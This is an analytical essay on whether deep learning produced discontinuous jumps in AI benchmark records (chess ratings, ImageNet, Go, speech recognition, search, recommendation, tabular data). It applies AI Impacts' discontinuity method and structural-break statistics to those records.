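In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, an idea that came from shogi programs. The network learned from scores that ordinary chess software had given to millions of positions by searching ahead, so it could estimate in one step roughly what a search would find.

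Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* compares two versions of the engine that differed only in how they scored positions. The version with the neural network was 93 Elo points stronger over 60,000 very fast games on one processor core, and 89 points stronger over 40,000 slightly longer games on eight cores. With hand-written scoring, Stockfish had gained about as much in each of 2014, 2015 and 2016. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that, with further tuning, Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor.

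The Computer Chess Index (2026) has tested each major release on the same processor, so it can show what happened to the trend afterwards. Each side gets 8 seconds plus a small amount per move in short games, 60 seconds in long games, and 144 seconds in very long games.

| Stockfish releases | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 (November 2016 to January 2020), points a year | 39 | 32 | 41 |
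| 11 to 12 (adds the network), total points | 168 | 105 | 90 |
| 12 to 18 (September 2020 to January 2026), points a year | 42 | 26 | 25 |

Adding a neural network to Stockfish produced something close to a one-time jump in its rating. The first release with the network gained as many points as Stockfish had been gaining in two to four years. After that, the average yearly gain stayed the same in short games and fell in longer ones, but progress was faster at first. Stockfish gained 66 to 106 points a year until October 2021, while its developers were still learning how to build and train such networks, and only 11 to 25 a year afterward. During the faster period, they combined their own training positions with billions that Leela had evaluated, which the Stockfish team called essential. AlphaZero's method therefore contributed to the record rating, even though Leela, its descendant, rarely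 held the record itself.

### Chess ratings in 2026

Stockfish is still improving. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18, released that January. But other programs are now very close. For Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, ranks Reckless first with 4101 points, followed by Stockfish 18 with 4093 and Leela with 4080. Each list sets its own zero point, so these ratings can't be compared with the Swedish ones.

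Draws make recent progress in chess hard to measure. In AlphaZero's long match, 839 of the 1,000 games were drawn. Even if AlphaZero had won all the others, its lead would have been only 56 Elo points. *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) argues that perfect play probably leads to a draw, so ratings must level off, and guesses that they will do so near 4000. The argument for a ceiling is sound, but there is little evidence for the figure of 4000.

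Stefan Pohl (2026) avoids many of these draws by starting games from openings that favour White, with each program playing both sides. In Pohl's tests, Stockfish 18 is 64 points stronger than Stockfish 16, compared with 20 to 44 points in the Computer Chess Index, which uses ordinary openings. From June 2023 to September 2026, Pohl's ratings rose by about 29 points a year. Some of the apparent slowdown since 2021 therefore comes from the way programs are tested. The near-flat Swedish ratings after 2020 are the weakest evidence of a slowdown, since they are based on long games, ordinary openings and a few hundred games per program.

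### Document search

Long before deep learning, researchers in document search often compared new methods with weak ones. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues collected results from two leading conferences, one from 1998 to 2008 and the other from 2004 to 2008. All the results were on standard test collections that NIST had built for its yearly search evaluations. Dozens of papers reported improvements, many of them statistically significant. But the methods they improved on often scored below the median system in the original NIST evaluation, and only a handful of the new results beat the best system in it.

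A field can publish gains like these for years without raising its record. Suppose the record is 100 and every paper improves on an old method that scores 80. Each paper can truthfully report a 10 percent improvement with a score of only 88.

In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural search. They gathered results from more than 100 papers that used Robust04, a collection of about half a million news articles and 250 queries, and found no upward trend in scores. The best average precision, which is higher when relevant documents are ranked nearer the top, was 0.369, from a 2009 system that merged the rankings of other systems. No neural method came close to that score. The team then used five neural models to reorder the results of a well-tuned older method, and only one significantly improved them.

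The verdict was soon out of date. Later in 2019, researchers including Jimmy Lin, one of the paper's authors, used BERT to score individual sentences and reached 0.370 on the same collection, Robust04. Robust04 has only 250 queries to train on, but BERT had already been trained on other text. Lin then published *The Neural Hype, Justified! A Recantation*. The gain was clearer on MS MARCO, a much larger set of real Bing queries, where Nogueira and Cho's BERT system beat the previous best score by 27 percent in January 2019.

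Neural search still doesn't beat older methods on every benchmark. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by how often they contain the words of the query and gives rare words more weight. On BrowseComp-Plus, a 2025 test of difficult research questions, GPT-5 answered 55.9 percent correctly when it searched with BM25 and 70.1 percent with a neural search model. But in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, also from 2025, Weller and colleagues tested search methods on very simple queries about who likes what. Leading neural models that represent each document as a single list of numbers ranked fewer than a fifth of the right documents in their top 100 results, and BM25 did far better.

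### Recommendation

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences, and could do so with reasonable effort for only seven. On the same data, they then tuned several simple methods, such as recommending whatever the most similar users had chosen. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

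The neural papers had generally tuned their own methods and left the older ones near their default settings. In 2019, Rendle, Zhang and Koren at Google carefully set up matrix factorisation, an older method that describes each user and each film with a short list of numbers. On a standard set of ten million film ratings, it beat every newer method published on that data in the previous five years.

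Research on public data still has this problem. In 2025, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach tested five newer neural methods that try to infer what a user currently wants, and each did worse than at least one traditional method.

Companies report better results with far more data. Meta said in 2024 that a recommendation network with 1.5 trillion parameters had improved its main measures by 12.4 percent in live tests. The Chinese video company Kuaishou reported in 2025 that its OneRec system increased the time people spent in its two apps by 0.54 percent in one and 1.24 percent in the other. Both companies compared new networks with older ones, so their results don't show how much deep learning gained over the methods that preceded it. No public record is long enough to show that, because companies can't easily share what their users clicked on.

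### Tables of data

Many practical problems involve data in tables, such as using a customer's age, income and past debts to predict whether they will repay a loan. The standard older methods combine hundreds of decision trees, each splitting the data with a series of simple questions.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared tree-based methods with neural networks on 45 data sets in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022). They limited training to about 10,000 rows and gave every method the same number of random attempts at finding good settings, so neither side had a weak baseline. The tree-based methods performed better at every tuning budget and ran faster.

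The researchers also altered the data to find out why the trees did better. Adding irrelevant columns hurt the networks more than the trees. Rotating the data, so that each column became a mixture of the original ones, reversed the ranking. Trees benefit from treating each column separately, because a column such as age usually means something by itself. The networks in the study did not do this by default and had to learn it from a few thousand rows.

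This changed in 2025 with TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described in *Nature* that January. It takes in a whole new table at once and makes predictions without further training. On data sets of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning. Later that year, TabArena, a broader comparison on 51 data sets, found that pretrained networks were best on small tables, while tree methods remained competitive on larger ones. In November, TabPFN's developers released a version for tables of up to 50,000 rows.

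Tree-based models continued to outperform deep learning on tabular data for more than a decade after AlexNet. The method that overtook them on small datasets relied on pretraining, as BERT had.

### Integer programming

Grace reported tests by Robert Bixby in which integer programming software roughly doubled in speed every year until 2007. Koch, Berthold and colleagues extended the record in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) by running old and new software on the same problems. The newer programs were about 50 times faster on the same hardware, or about 22 percent faster each year. Computers also became about 20 times faster over that period, making the total speedup about 1,000-fold.

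Progress may have slowed less than the two figures suggest. Koch and colleagues could calculate a speedup only for problems that the old software could solve, and they note that many previously unsolvable problems now take seconds.

The improvements came mostly from simplifying problems before solving them, ruling out bad solutions earlier, and making better choices about which part of a problem to split next. Researchers have trained networks to make some of these choices, and DeepMind reported large gains in 2020 on families of similar problems. But the leading general-purpose solvers still rely mainly on hand-designed methods, partly because they have to prove that no better solution exists, and a network can't supply that proof.

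### Why these records kept their course

Chess programs already played much better on faster hardware before deep learning. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeatedly halved the computation that Stockfish 8 could use for each move. A halving lowered its rating by 335 points at the lowest level tested and by 14 points at the highest. For most of the history of chess programs, then, faster processors brought large gains with no change of method. Go programs had no comparable advantage before 2006, which helps explain why new methods changed their record so much more. By 2020 extra hardware added little strength in chess, and ratings kept rising mostly because of better software, including the neural network.

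Timing is a better explanation for text, document search and small tables. In each field, the first neural methods roughly matched the old record or fell short of it, and pretrained networks broke the record some years later. Anyone judging these fields in 2017 would have concluded that deep learning had left the trend unchanged. Integer programming could still follow the same pattern.

Weak baselines explain why so many papers reported gains while the record stayed flat. Tuning the older methods better removes these gains in recommendation and early neural search, but it can't remove Stockfish's gain, because the team tested its neural network against a hand-written evaluation function that volunteers had been tuning for years.

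A ceiling on a benchmark would make real gains look small. If there is one, measured gains should grow when games are harder to draw or the test is harder to saturate. Chess partly fits this pattern. The neural network added 168 rating points in short games, where programs make more mistakes, and 90 in very long ones. Even the larger gain is smaller than Stockfish's gain from ordinary improvements in 2013.

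## How many years of earlier progress did each jump equal?

AlexNet's jump on ImageNet equaled three to six years of earlier progress. The largest jump in the Swedish chess ratings, in 2008, equaled about four years and had nothing to do with deep learning. For Go and speech recognition, the calculation can give almost any answer, depending on which earlier period is used to set the trend.

AI Impacts measures each jump by how long the old trend would have taken to produce the same gain. This makes results in different units comparable, such as a 9-point fall in error rate and a gain of 3.5 handicap stones or 100 Elo points.

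### AI Impacts' method

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the method as the group used it in December 2019. The central formula is

jump in years = (new record − last record) / past yearly rate − years since the last record

Suppose the last record was 600 units, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump equals 95 years of earlier progress.

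To get the numbers for the formula, the researchers work through several steps:

1. They choose something to measure, such as the weight of cotton that one worker can clean in a day. They favour measures that seem likely to contain a jump and for which data are easy to find.
2. They choose the past trend. They treat it as a straight line or an exponential curve unless it is very clearly something else, and they can start it partway through the record if progress had visibly changed pace.
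3. They calculate the trend's yearly rate from its first and last points, without fitting a line to the points in between.
4. They apply the formula to each new record that has at least two earlier points.
5. They call a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

The formula subtracts the years that passed, so progress that only returns a field to its earlier trend doesn't count as a jump. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once, its jump is zero years.

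A researcher also judges by eye whether each jump clearly departs from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls the jump robust if it does. When earlier records are few and scattered, many lines fit them about equally well, so a new point can be decades ahead of the best-guess line without being surprising.

Under the last rule, the researchers compare the first record after a jump with the old trend. If the step to that record is fast too, they start a new trend at the third point. This keeps one lucky result from changing the baseline, but the researchers can recognise a faster rate only after the fact.

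### AlexNet

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses the winning error rates of 28.2 percent in 2010, 25.8 percent in 2011 and 16.4 percent in 2012. The table applies the formula on three scales.

| Scale | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Years of progress | Minus the year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error (percentage points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
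| Log error (halvings) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal (photographs per error) | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

These jumps round to three, four and six years of earlier progress. AI Impacts considers the log and reciprocal scales more plausible than raw error, and concludes that AlexNet wasn't a ten-year jump on any of the three scales.

AlexNet could not have been a ten-year jump on raw error. At 2.4 points a year, ten years of progress beyond that year's expected gain required a drop of 26.4 points. The 2011 winner's error rate was only 25.8 percent, so even a perfect system would have fallen just short. The finding that AlexNet fell below ten years is therefore much less informative than it sounds, at least for raw error. On log error, AlexNet would have needed an error rate of 9.7 percent, which no system reached until 2014. On the reciprocal scale, it would have needed 13.3 percent.

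The past rate is also very uncertain, because it rests on only two data points before AlexNet, the minimum needed to calculate a rate. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner's error had been one percentage point higher, at 26.8 percent, AlexNet's jump would have equaled about six years of earlier progress on raw error, nine on log error and twelve on the reciprocal of error. If it had been one point lower, the figures would have been one and a half, two and three years. Only four teams competed in 2011, so the winning score could easily have differed by a point.

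Changing the test makes less difference than that. On the 2010 photographs, the three scales give 2.5, 3.5 and 4.8 years.

AlexNet's results differ by a factor of two between scales, a smaller gap than for some other records. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere applied a similar calculation to the fastest trip around the world. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of the trend in travel time, but 27.5 years ahead of the trend in its logarithm. Sempere notes that the linear trend in travel time would eventually have predicted negative times. A linear trend in raw error has the same problem.

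### Chess

The Swedish ratings are a much better baseline because they include a leading program for every year since 1984. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats their growth as linear and finds no jump up to 2018 that equaled ten years of earlier progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years, and it stands out mainly because the rest of the record is so regular.

New test machines caused part of the jump. The Swedish association switched that year to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and Grace reports that this raised the average program's rating by 120 points. That equals more than two years of progress at the earlier pace of about 50 points a year. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Two other rating lists also jumped when it appeared, although neither had changed its hardware, so the rise didn't come only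 from changes in the Swedish tests. Without the new machines, the jump would probably have equalled about two years of earlier progress.

The same formula can be applied to Stockfish's first neural network, released in September 2020. In the Computer Chess Index's tests, the jump equaled 3.7 years of earlier progress in short games, 2.7 in long games and 1.6 in very long games. These figures are based on the rates of progress over the previous three years and subtract the seven months since the previous release. The Swedish list shows no jump, because its leader gained only its usual amount in 2020.

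The jump in chess when deep learning arrived looks no larger than an earlier one that came from ordinary software and a hardware upgrade. AlexNet's jump was about the same size. A few years of extra progress can come from many sources, so the size of a jump alone doesn't identify its cause.

### Go

AI Impacts wanted a case study of Go but never published one. In its list of suggested research projects, quoted by Sempere, the group called recent Go programs a "particularly important" case to check, using Elo ratings adjusted for hardware. Nobody seems to have a long Elo series for Go programs, but the games on computer-go.info and Wedd's rules for converting handicaps provide a series measured in stones.

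By March 2016, AlphaGo had played at 9 dan, 3.5 stones above the 5.5 dan that Zen reached in March 2012 and DolBaram matched in March 2015. The number of years of progress this jump equals depends on which of the two earlier dates counts as the last data point before AlphaGo, and on the past rate of progress. The table uses three rates: the average of all leading programs since 1991, the average since Monte Carlo programs began beating professionals at handicap games in August 2008, and a round figure of one stone a year. The round figure comes from Grace, who found that Zen was gaining close to one dan a year on the KGS server and that the Ing challenges implied slightly less.

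| Past trend | Counting from March 2012 | Counting from March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All leading programs since 1991 | 0.2 years ahead | 3.8 years ahead |
| Monte Carlo programs since 2008 | 1.7 years behind | 3.2 years ahead |
| One stone a year | 0.5 years behind | 2.5 years ahead |

AI Impacts' rule about late catch-ups supports using the first column, since DolBaram's win set no new record. By that rule, AlphaGo only made up for the progress that Go programs had missed since 2012. But someone forecasting in March 2015 would have started from the strength of programs at the time, and AlphaGo would have been about three years ahead of their forecast. Extrapolating only from the flat period between 2012 and 2015 is even worse, because the past rate is then zero and any improvement is infinitely many years ahead.

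If AlphaGo's two matches count as separate records, the win over Fan Hui in October 2015 was about two years behind the trend since 1991, and the win over Lee Sedol five months later was a jump of 2.6 years. The first figure probably underrates AlphaGo, since a win shows only a program's minimum strength.

DeepMind's Elo ratings make AlphaGo look much further ahead. From GNU Go, representing the best methods of 2006, to Crazy Stone in 2015, ratings rose by about 170 points a year. At that rate, AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone was worth about

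- 2 years with one graphics processor
- 6 years on a single machine with eight
- 7 years on the cluster that beat Fan Hui
- 10 years for the version that beat Lee Sedol.

The last figure would just reach AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump. Yudkowsky's claim of at least a decade was about the win over Fan Hui, for which the figure is seven years.

These estimates deserve less weight than the ones in stones, because their past rate is based on only two programs and Elo gaps may be inflated. The handicap games have their own problems, but they provide eight data points over more than 23 years before AlphaGo. Estimates from these games range between zero and four years of earlier progress.

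### Speech recognition

Speech recognition has a usable series on the 2000 Switchboard test, which best shows what can go wrong with this measure. Microsoft's deep network of August 2011 barely improved on Cambridge's score of April 2002. The gain equaled about three months of progress at the 2000–2002 rate but took more than nine years, so the first deep learning result was about nine years behind the trend.

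The next record in the series is IBM's 8.0 percent in May 2015, which halved the error rate. The table shows how many years of earlier progress that jump equaled, measured in log error, under three past trends.

| Past trend | Halvings a year | IBM's jump in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 0.11 | 5 years |
| 2000–2011 | 0.023 | 40 years |
| 2002–2011 | 0.003 | 350 years |

The same result can count as a modest jump or as more than three centuries of earlier progress. The largest figure comes from dividing by a very small amount of earlier progress, since the 2011 network beat the 2002 score by only about 60 words. If that network had made 21 more errors, the jump would have been around 530 years, and with 21 fewer it would have been around 260.

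AI Impacts doesn't count a new record as a jump if it expects that earlier data are missing. This series leaves out IBM's 2004 system, which was probably far better than Cambridge's, so by that standard the 2015 record probably shouldn't count as a jump of any size.

Including the missing system gives a very different result. IBM halved its error rate on the 2003 test between 2004 and 2017. That improvement would have taken about nine years at the 2000–2002 pace, or a little over four at the faster 2003–2004 pace. It took 13, so the 2017 system was four to nine years behind the old trend. The plateau made the first networks look late and their successors look centuries early, but neither impression is much evidence of how well deep learning worked.

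### How large are jumps in other technologies?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in April 2020, covers ImageNet and chess as well as ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies. The researchers started with about ninety suggestions and examined 38 trends.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least ten years | 20 |
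| Trends with a jump of at least a hundred years | 15 |
| Events that caused a robust jump of more than a hundred years | 10 |

The AI jumps are small compared with those in some other technologies. Neither ImageNet nor chess had a jump of ten years or more. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about 350 years ahead of the trend in speed.

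That doesn't show that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and many suggestions came from people who already thought a particular invention had been sudden. It therefore treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Someone suggested AlexNet for the same reason, but it turned out to be one of the smaller jumps.

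It is fairer to compare AI benchmarks with trends in product performance than with technological trends in general. AI Impacts separates trends in single product features, such as a ship's size, from trends in performance, which come close to measuring the purpose of the whole activity, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean. Benchmark records seem closer to the second kind, since the systems are meant to recognise objects and win games. The 16 feature trends had an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, while the six performance trends had only two in total, both under a hundred years. Compared with those six, the absence of a large jump in AI looks fairly ordinary, though six trends is a small sample.

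A hundred-year jump may also be nearly impossible in a field as young as AI. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beating every human player. The first Go program dates from 1968, so it took less than 50 years to get from there to beating every human player. A jump equal to a hundred years of average progress would be more than twice as large as that entire improvement. Bridges and ships improved slowly for centuries, which made it much easier for one project to get a hundred years ahead.

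The size of even some famous jumps depends on the assumed trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper faster than an exponential. Sempere avoided extrapolation by checking when someone next built a longer passenger ship. That happened in 1899, so by that measure the lead was 41 years.

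Sempere's second measure gives one year for AlexNet, because nine teams beat its score in the 2013 contest. This measure is harsh on inventions that rivals can copy. The nine teams beat AlexNet mostly by using convolutional networks themselves, whereas nobody was quick to copy a ship that was too big for its market.

### When a jump starts a faster trend

After a jump, progress often continues at a faster rate than before. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* tracks the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance. That record rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year from 1911 to 1986, when it reached 35 kelvin. In 1987 a new ceramic raised it to 93 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

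Another material reached 105 kelvin later in 1987. At the old rate, those 12 extra kelvin would have equaled 29 years of progress, but AI Impacts counts them as only ten because the first jump had already raised the average rate since 1911 to more than 1 kelvin a year. The method recalculates the past rate after every record, so each jump makes the next one count as fewer years of progress.

Airspeed records followed a similar pattern. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds one jump between 1903 and 1976. In 1956, a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, beat the previous record by 19 years' worth of earlier progress. Records had been rising by 16 miles an hour a year, and from then until 1965 they rose by 129 miles an hour a year.

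Grace (2020) found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the study's 38 trends. In 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, and the pattern may be unusually common among trends that people suggested because of their sudden progress. If the pattern holds more widely, a forecaster who sees a jump should raise their estimate of the odds of further fast progress, instead of assuming the old rate will return.

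But the rate of progress can also change a lot without producing a jump that the method detects. AI Impacts (2019) looked at land speed records, whose growth rose from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars. No car was ever ten years ahead of a single straight line through all the earlier records. The researchers found four jumps, of 12 to 25 years, only when they divided the record into several lines.

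ImageNet shows a milder version of the same effect. Extending AI Impacts' calculation past AlexNet, using log error and always measuring the past rate from 2010 to the previous winner, puts none of the next five winners even one year ahead. Each fast year raised the rate that the next year had to beat. At the 2010–2011 rate, however, the progress made in the six years to 2017 would have taken 27 years, so the 2017 winner was 21 years ahead. AlexNet accounts for only about four of those 21 years, and the rest built up gradually.

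The 21-year figure is as uncertain as the estimate for AlexNet's jump because both depend on the same two contests. If log error was actually falling twice as fast before 2012 as estimated, the 2017 winner was about eight years ahead of the trend.

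## Can statistics tell a jump from a steeper slope in so few records?

Statistics usually can't tell a jump from a steeper slope on a single benchmark. For example, a standard test can't reject the possibility that the logarithm of ImageNet's winning error rate followed one straight line from 2010 to 2017, with no break at AlexNet. Most other records from those years are just as short or have long gaps. Comparing several fields helps a little, because deep learning reached them at different times. Researchers have more data on whether AI progress sped up in 2024, but the evidence for a break is still weaker than it first appears.

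### Testing a date chosen in advance

Economists developed many of the tools while studying national income. In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) allowed for a change in a trend's level (c in the equation for level shifts and slope changes), a change in its growth rate (d), or both. Perron placed a change in level at the 1929 crash and a change in growth rate after the 1973 oil shock.

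With enough data, economists can find both a jump and a change in slope at once. Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, studied up to 130 years of output from 16 countries. Most countries grew steadily for decades, suffered a sudden fall in output, and then grew roughly twice as fast as before for decades more.

The simplest test for a break at a known date is the Chow test. A researcher fits one line to the whole record and adds up the squared distances between the line and the points, which gives a total S₁. Fitting separate lines before and after the chosen date gives a smaller total, S₂. For n points, the test statistic is

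F = ((S₁ − S₂)/2) / (S₂/(n − 4))

A large F means that the break removes more error than two extra coefficients would usually remove by chance.

For the ImageNet contest, with log error in halvings and a break at 2012, S₁ is 0.30 and S₂ is 0.19, so F is about 1.2. It would have to exceed 6.9 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and a record with no break would produce an F at least as high as 1.2 about 38 percent of the time. The single line falls by 0.58 halvings a year and explains 98 percent of the variation in the eight winning scores.

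The two separate lines imply a jump of 0.57 halvings and a slope that rose by 0.48 halvings a year, both large. But the 95 percent interval for the change in slope runs from a slowdown of 0.4 halvings a year to a speedup of 1.3, and the interval for the jump runs from −0.9 to 2.0 halvings. The eight scores are compatible with a jump, a faster rate, both or neither, so they are not evidence that AlexNet changed nothing.

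Only two contests came before AlexNet. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so those contests can't show how much scores usually vary around the trend, and no test is possible from them alone. The figures above assume that scores varied as much before 2012 as they did afterwards.

### Why searching for the date raises the bar

A Chow test is valid only if the researcher didn't choose the break date by looking at the data. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists "know" it slowed growth because a slowdown followed it, so they can't use the same data and the usual thresholds to test whether it did.

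The year 2012 has the same problem, since it became famous because errors fell so far. Takeover dates have a further problem, because a deep network can take a record only by beating it, which guarantees some gain on that date. It would be better to use a date chosen independently of the benchmark results, such as 2007, when programmers gained easier access to graphics processors. But that means guessing how many years the effect should take to appear.

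The alternative is to run the test at every possible date and keep the strongest result. Testing many dates makes it more likely that one will look like a break by chance, so the strongest result has to pass a higher threshold. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, calculated these thresholds by simulation. The table compares a date fixed in advance with a search over the middle 70 percent of a record. Its statistic is on a different scale from F, but larger values again mean stronger evidence.

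| What may change | Fixed date, 5% level | Fixed date, 1% level | Searched date, 10% level | Searched date, 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient, such as the slope | 3.8 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Two coefficients, such as level and slope | 6.0 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.7 |

A result that barely reaches the 1 percent significance level when the date is fixed in advance would not reach even the 10 percent level if the date were chosen by searching the data.

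These thresholds are only a rough guide for benchmark trends. Hansen points out that a regression on time itself needs different ones. The standard thresholds can also be much too lenient for small samples. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, searched for a break in a forecasting model of US economic growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. Under the standard theory, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance alone was 0.8 percent. In a simulation fitted to the data, it was 10.6 percent. That series had about 200 observations, while the ImageNet contest has eight.

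Searching for the break date can also weaken published findings. In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, Zivot and Andrews objected to Perron's treatment of 1929 and 1973 as dates known in advance. When they estimated the dates from the data, the evidence became weaker for several of Perron's series.

A search for a break produces an estimated date, but the estimate may not be precise. For the growth model, one standard method gave a three-year 90 percent interval for the break, from 1979 to 1982. A more cautious method gave a thirty-year interval, from 1981 to 2011. Hansen recommends calculating both.

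Jushan Bai and Perron extended the search to records with several breaks. That would suit speech recognition, where progress seems to have slowed after 2004 and sped up after 2011. But three separate lines and two break dates take eight numbers to describe, so such a model could fit eight yearly scores very closely whatever the actual trend was.

### How many years would be enough?

A slope estimated from n yearly points has a standard error, or typical error, of

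σ·√(12/(n(n² − 1)))

where σ is the typical distance of the points from the trend line. For five points this is 0.32σ, and for ten it is 0.11σ. For two points, it is 1.41σ.

The next table shows the smallest change in slope that a test would detect 80 percent of the time, at the 5 percent significance level and with the date of the change fixed in advance. The last column uses the winning ImageNet scores from 2012 to 2017, for which σ is about 0.22 halvings, or 16 percent of the error rate.

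| Yearly points on each side | Error in each slope | Smallest detectable change | With ImageNet's scatter (halvings a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71σ | 2.8σ | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.32σ | 1.25σ | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.11σ | 0.44σ | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.04σ | 0.15σ | 0.03 |

If progress doubled from 0.25 to 0.5 halvings a year, a test with five years on each side would miss the change more than a fifth of the time. Searching for the date of the change would raise the smallest detectable change by roughly a third. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they assume the researcher already knows σ.

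The shorter side of the record limits how precisely a change in slope can be measured. The Swedish chess ratings cover 36 years before a program with a neural network took the lead, but only four years from then on. The old slope is therefore measured very well, but the new slope has an error of 0.45σ however long the earlier record is.

Extra years help much less with measuring a jump than with measuring a slope. Doubling the data from five to ten years on each side reduces the error in a slope by about two thirds, but the error in the jump only falls from 1.3σ to 0.9σ. With ImageNet's scatter and five years on each side, a test would often miss a jump that cut the error rate by 40 percent.

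Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by running old and new systems on the same test, as the AlexNet and Seide teams did. These comparisons measure the immediate gain from a new method without a trend line, but they can't show how quickly either method would have improved afterwards.

### Where benchmark records break the rules

All these calculations treat each year's distance from the trend as independent of the last. In benchmark records it rarely is, because each team starts from the previous winner's methods. An unusually good idea therefore raises every later score as well.

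Economists call the extreme case a unit root, in which every surprise shifts the series permanently. Such a series can drift into long stretches of fast and slow growth even though its underlying behaviour hasn't changed. Perron studied how to tell this drift from steady growth with one real break, and found that standard tests can mistake a trend with a real break for a unit root however long the series is.

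If ImageNet gains were permanent surprises of this kind, it would make sense to compare each year's gain with the others. The gain in 2011 was 0.13 halvings, and the next six averaged 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Chance would produce a gap that large about 15 percent of the time. More years would also help less than the table suggests, since going from five points to ten would reduce the error in the slope by a third instead of two thirds.

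Public health researchers call this kind of analysis an interrupted time series and have tested it on artificial data with known breaks. In one such test, published in 2021, Turner and colleagues found that every method they tried underestimated the correlation between neighbouring errors, which made the results look more certain than they were. For series with fewer than 12 points, they preferred ordinary least squares, which does not correct for the correlation.

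Records can also rise without any real progress, because they preserve lucky scores. If 20 equally good systems enter a contest every year and their scores differ only by luck, following a bell curve, the record will average 1.9 standard deviations above their true level after one year, 2.2 after two, 2.4 after four and 2.7 after eight. A break test could falsely detect fast progress followed by a slowdown. The effect is tiny on ImageNet but matters for small benchmarks.

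Gaps between scores also make a break hard to date. The scores on the 2000 Switchboard test include none between 2002 and 2011. A break in any of those years would fit equally well, so no method could tell from these scores when it happened. Ceilings on scores also bend the trend, usually toward a slowdown.

People also tend to study benchmarks whose records moved dramatically. Simon Ott and colleagues avoided some of this selection bias in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), which covers 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. They describe three shapes of progress: continuous growth, saturation or stagnation, and stagnation followed by a burst. Progress on individual tasks usually followed no clear pattern, and many benchmarks were never widely used.

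Most of those results date from after deep learning took over, so they can't show what the takeover changed. But they show that bursts are common even when the general method stays the same. A burst that coincides with a takeover is therefore weaker evidence of the takeover's effect than it would be if records normally improved smoothly.

### Comparing fields that switched at different times

Seven fields that switched to deep learning at different times provide more information than one field would. When a field switches, researchers can compare its progress with that of fields still using older methods. This comparison removes the effect of anything that helps all the fields equally.

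From 2012 to 2015, ImageNet errors fell by about 40 percent a year. Over the same period the best Go programs barely improved, and chess ratings rose a little more slowly than before. Faster processors alone can't explain this difference, because they were available to every field. Go programs then improved rapidly once developers added deep networks. Seeing progress speed up at different dates, each time after deep networks were adopted, is better evidence of deep learning's effect than a break in any one record.

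The comparison has to use fields that haven't adopted deep learning yet. Suppose that field A adopts it in 2012 and field B in 2016, and that each gains 1 point a year before adoption and 2 points a year after. If a researcher uses A as the control and compares each field's average score in 2012–2016 with its average in 2016–2020, A's average rises by 8 points and B's by 6. Deep learning would then seem to have lowered B's score by 2 points, although it doubled B's rate of progress. Common regression methods can include comparisons like this without the researcher noticing.

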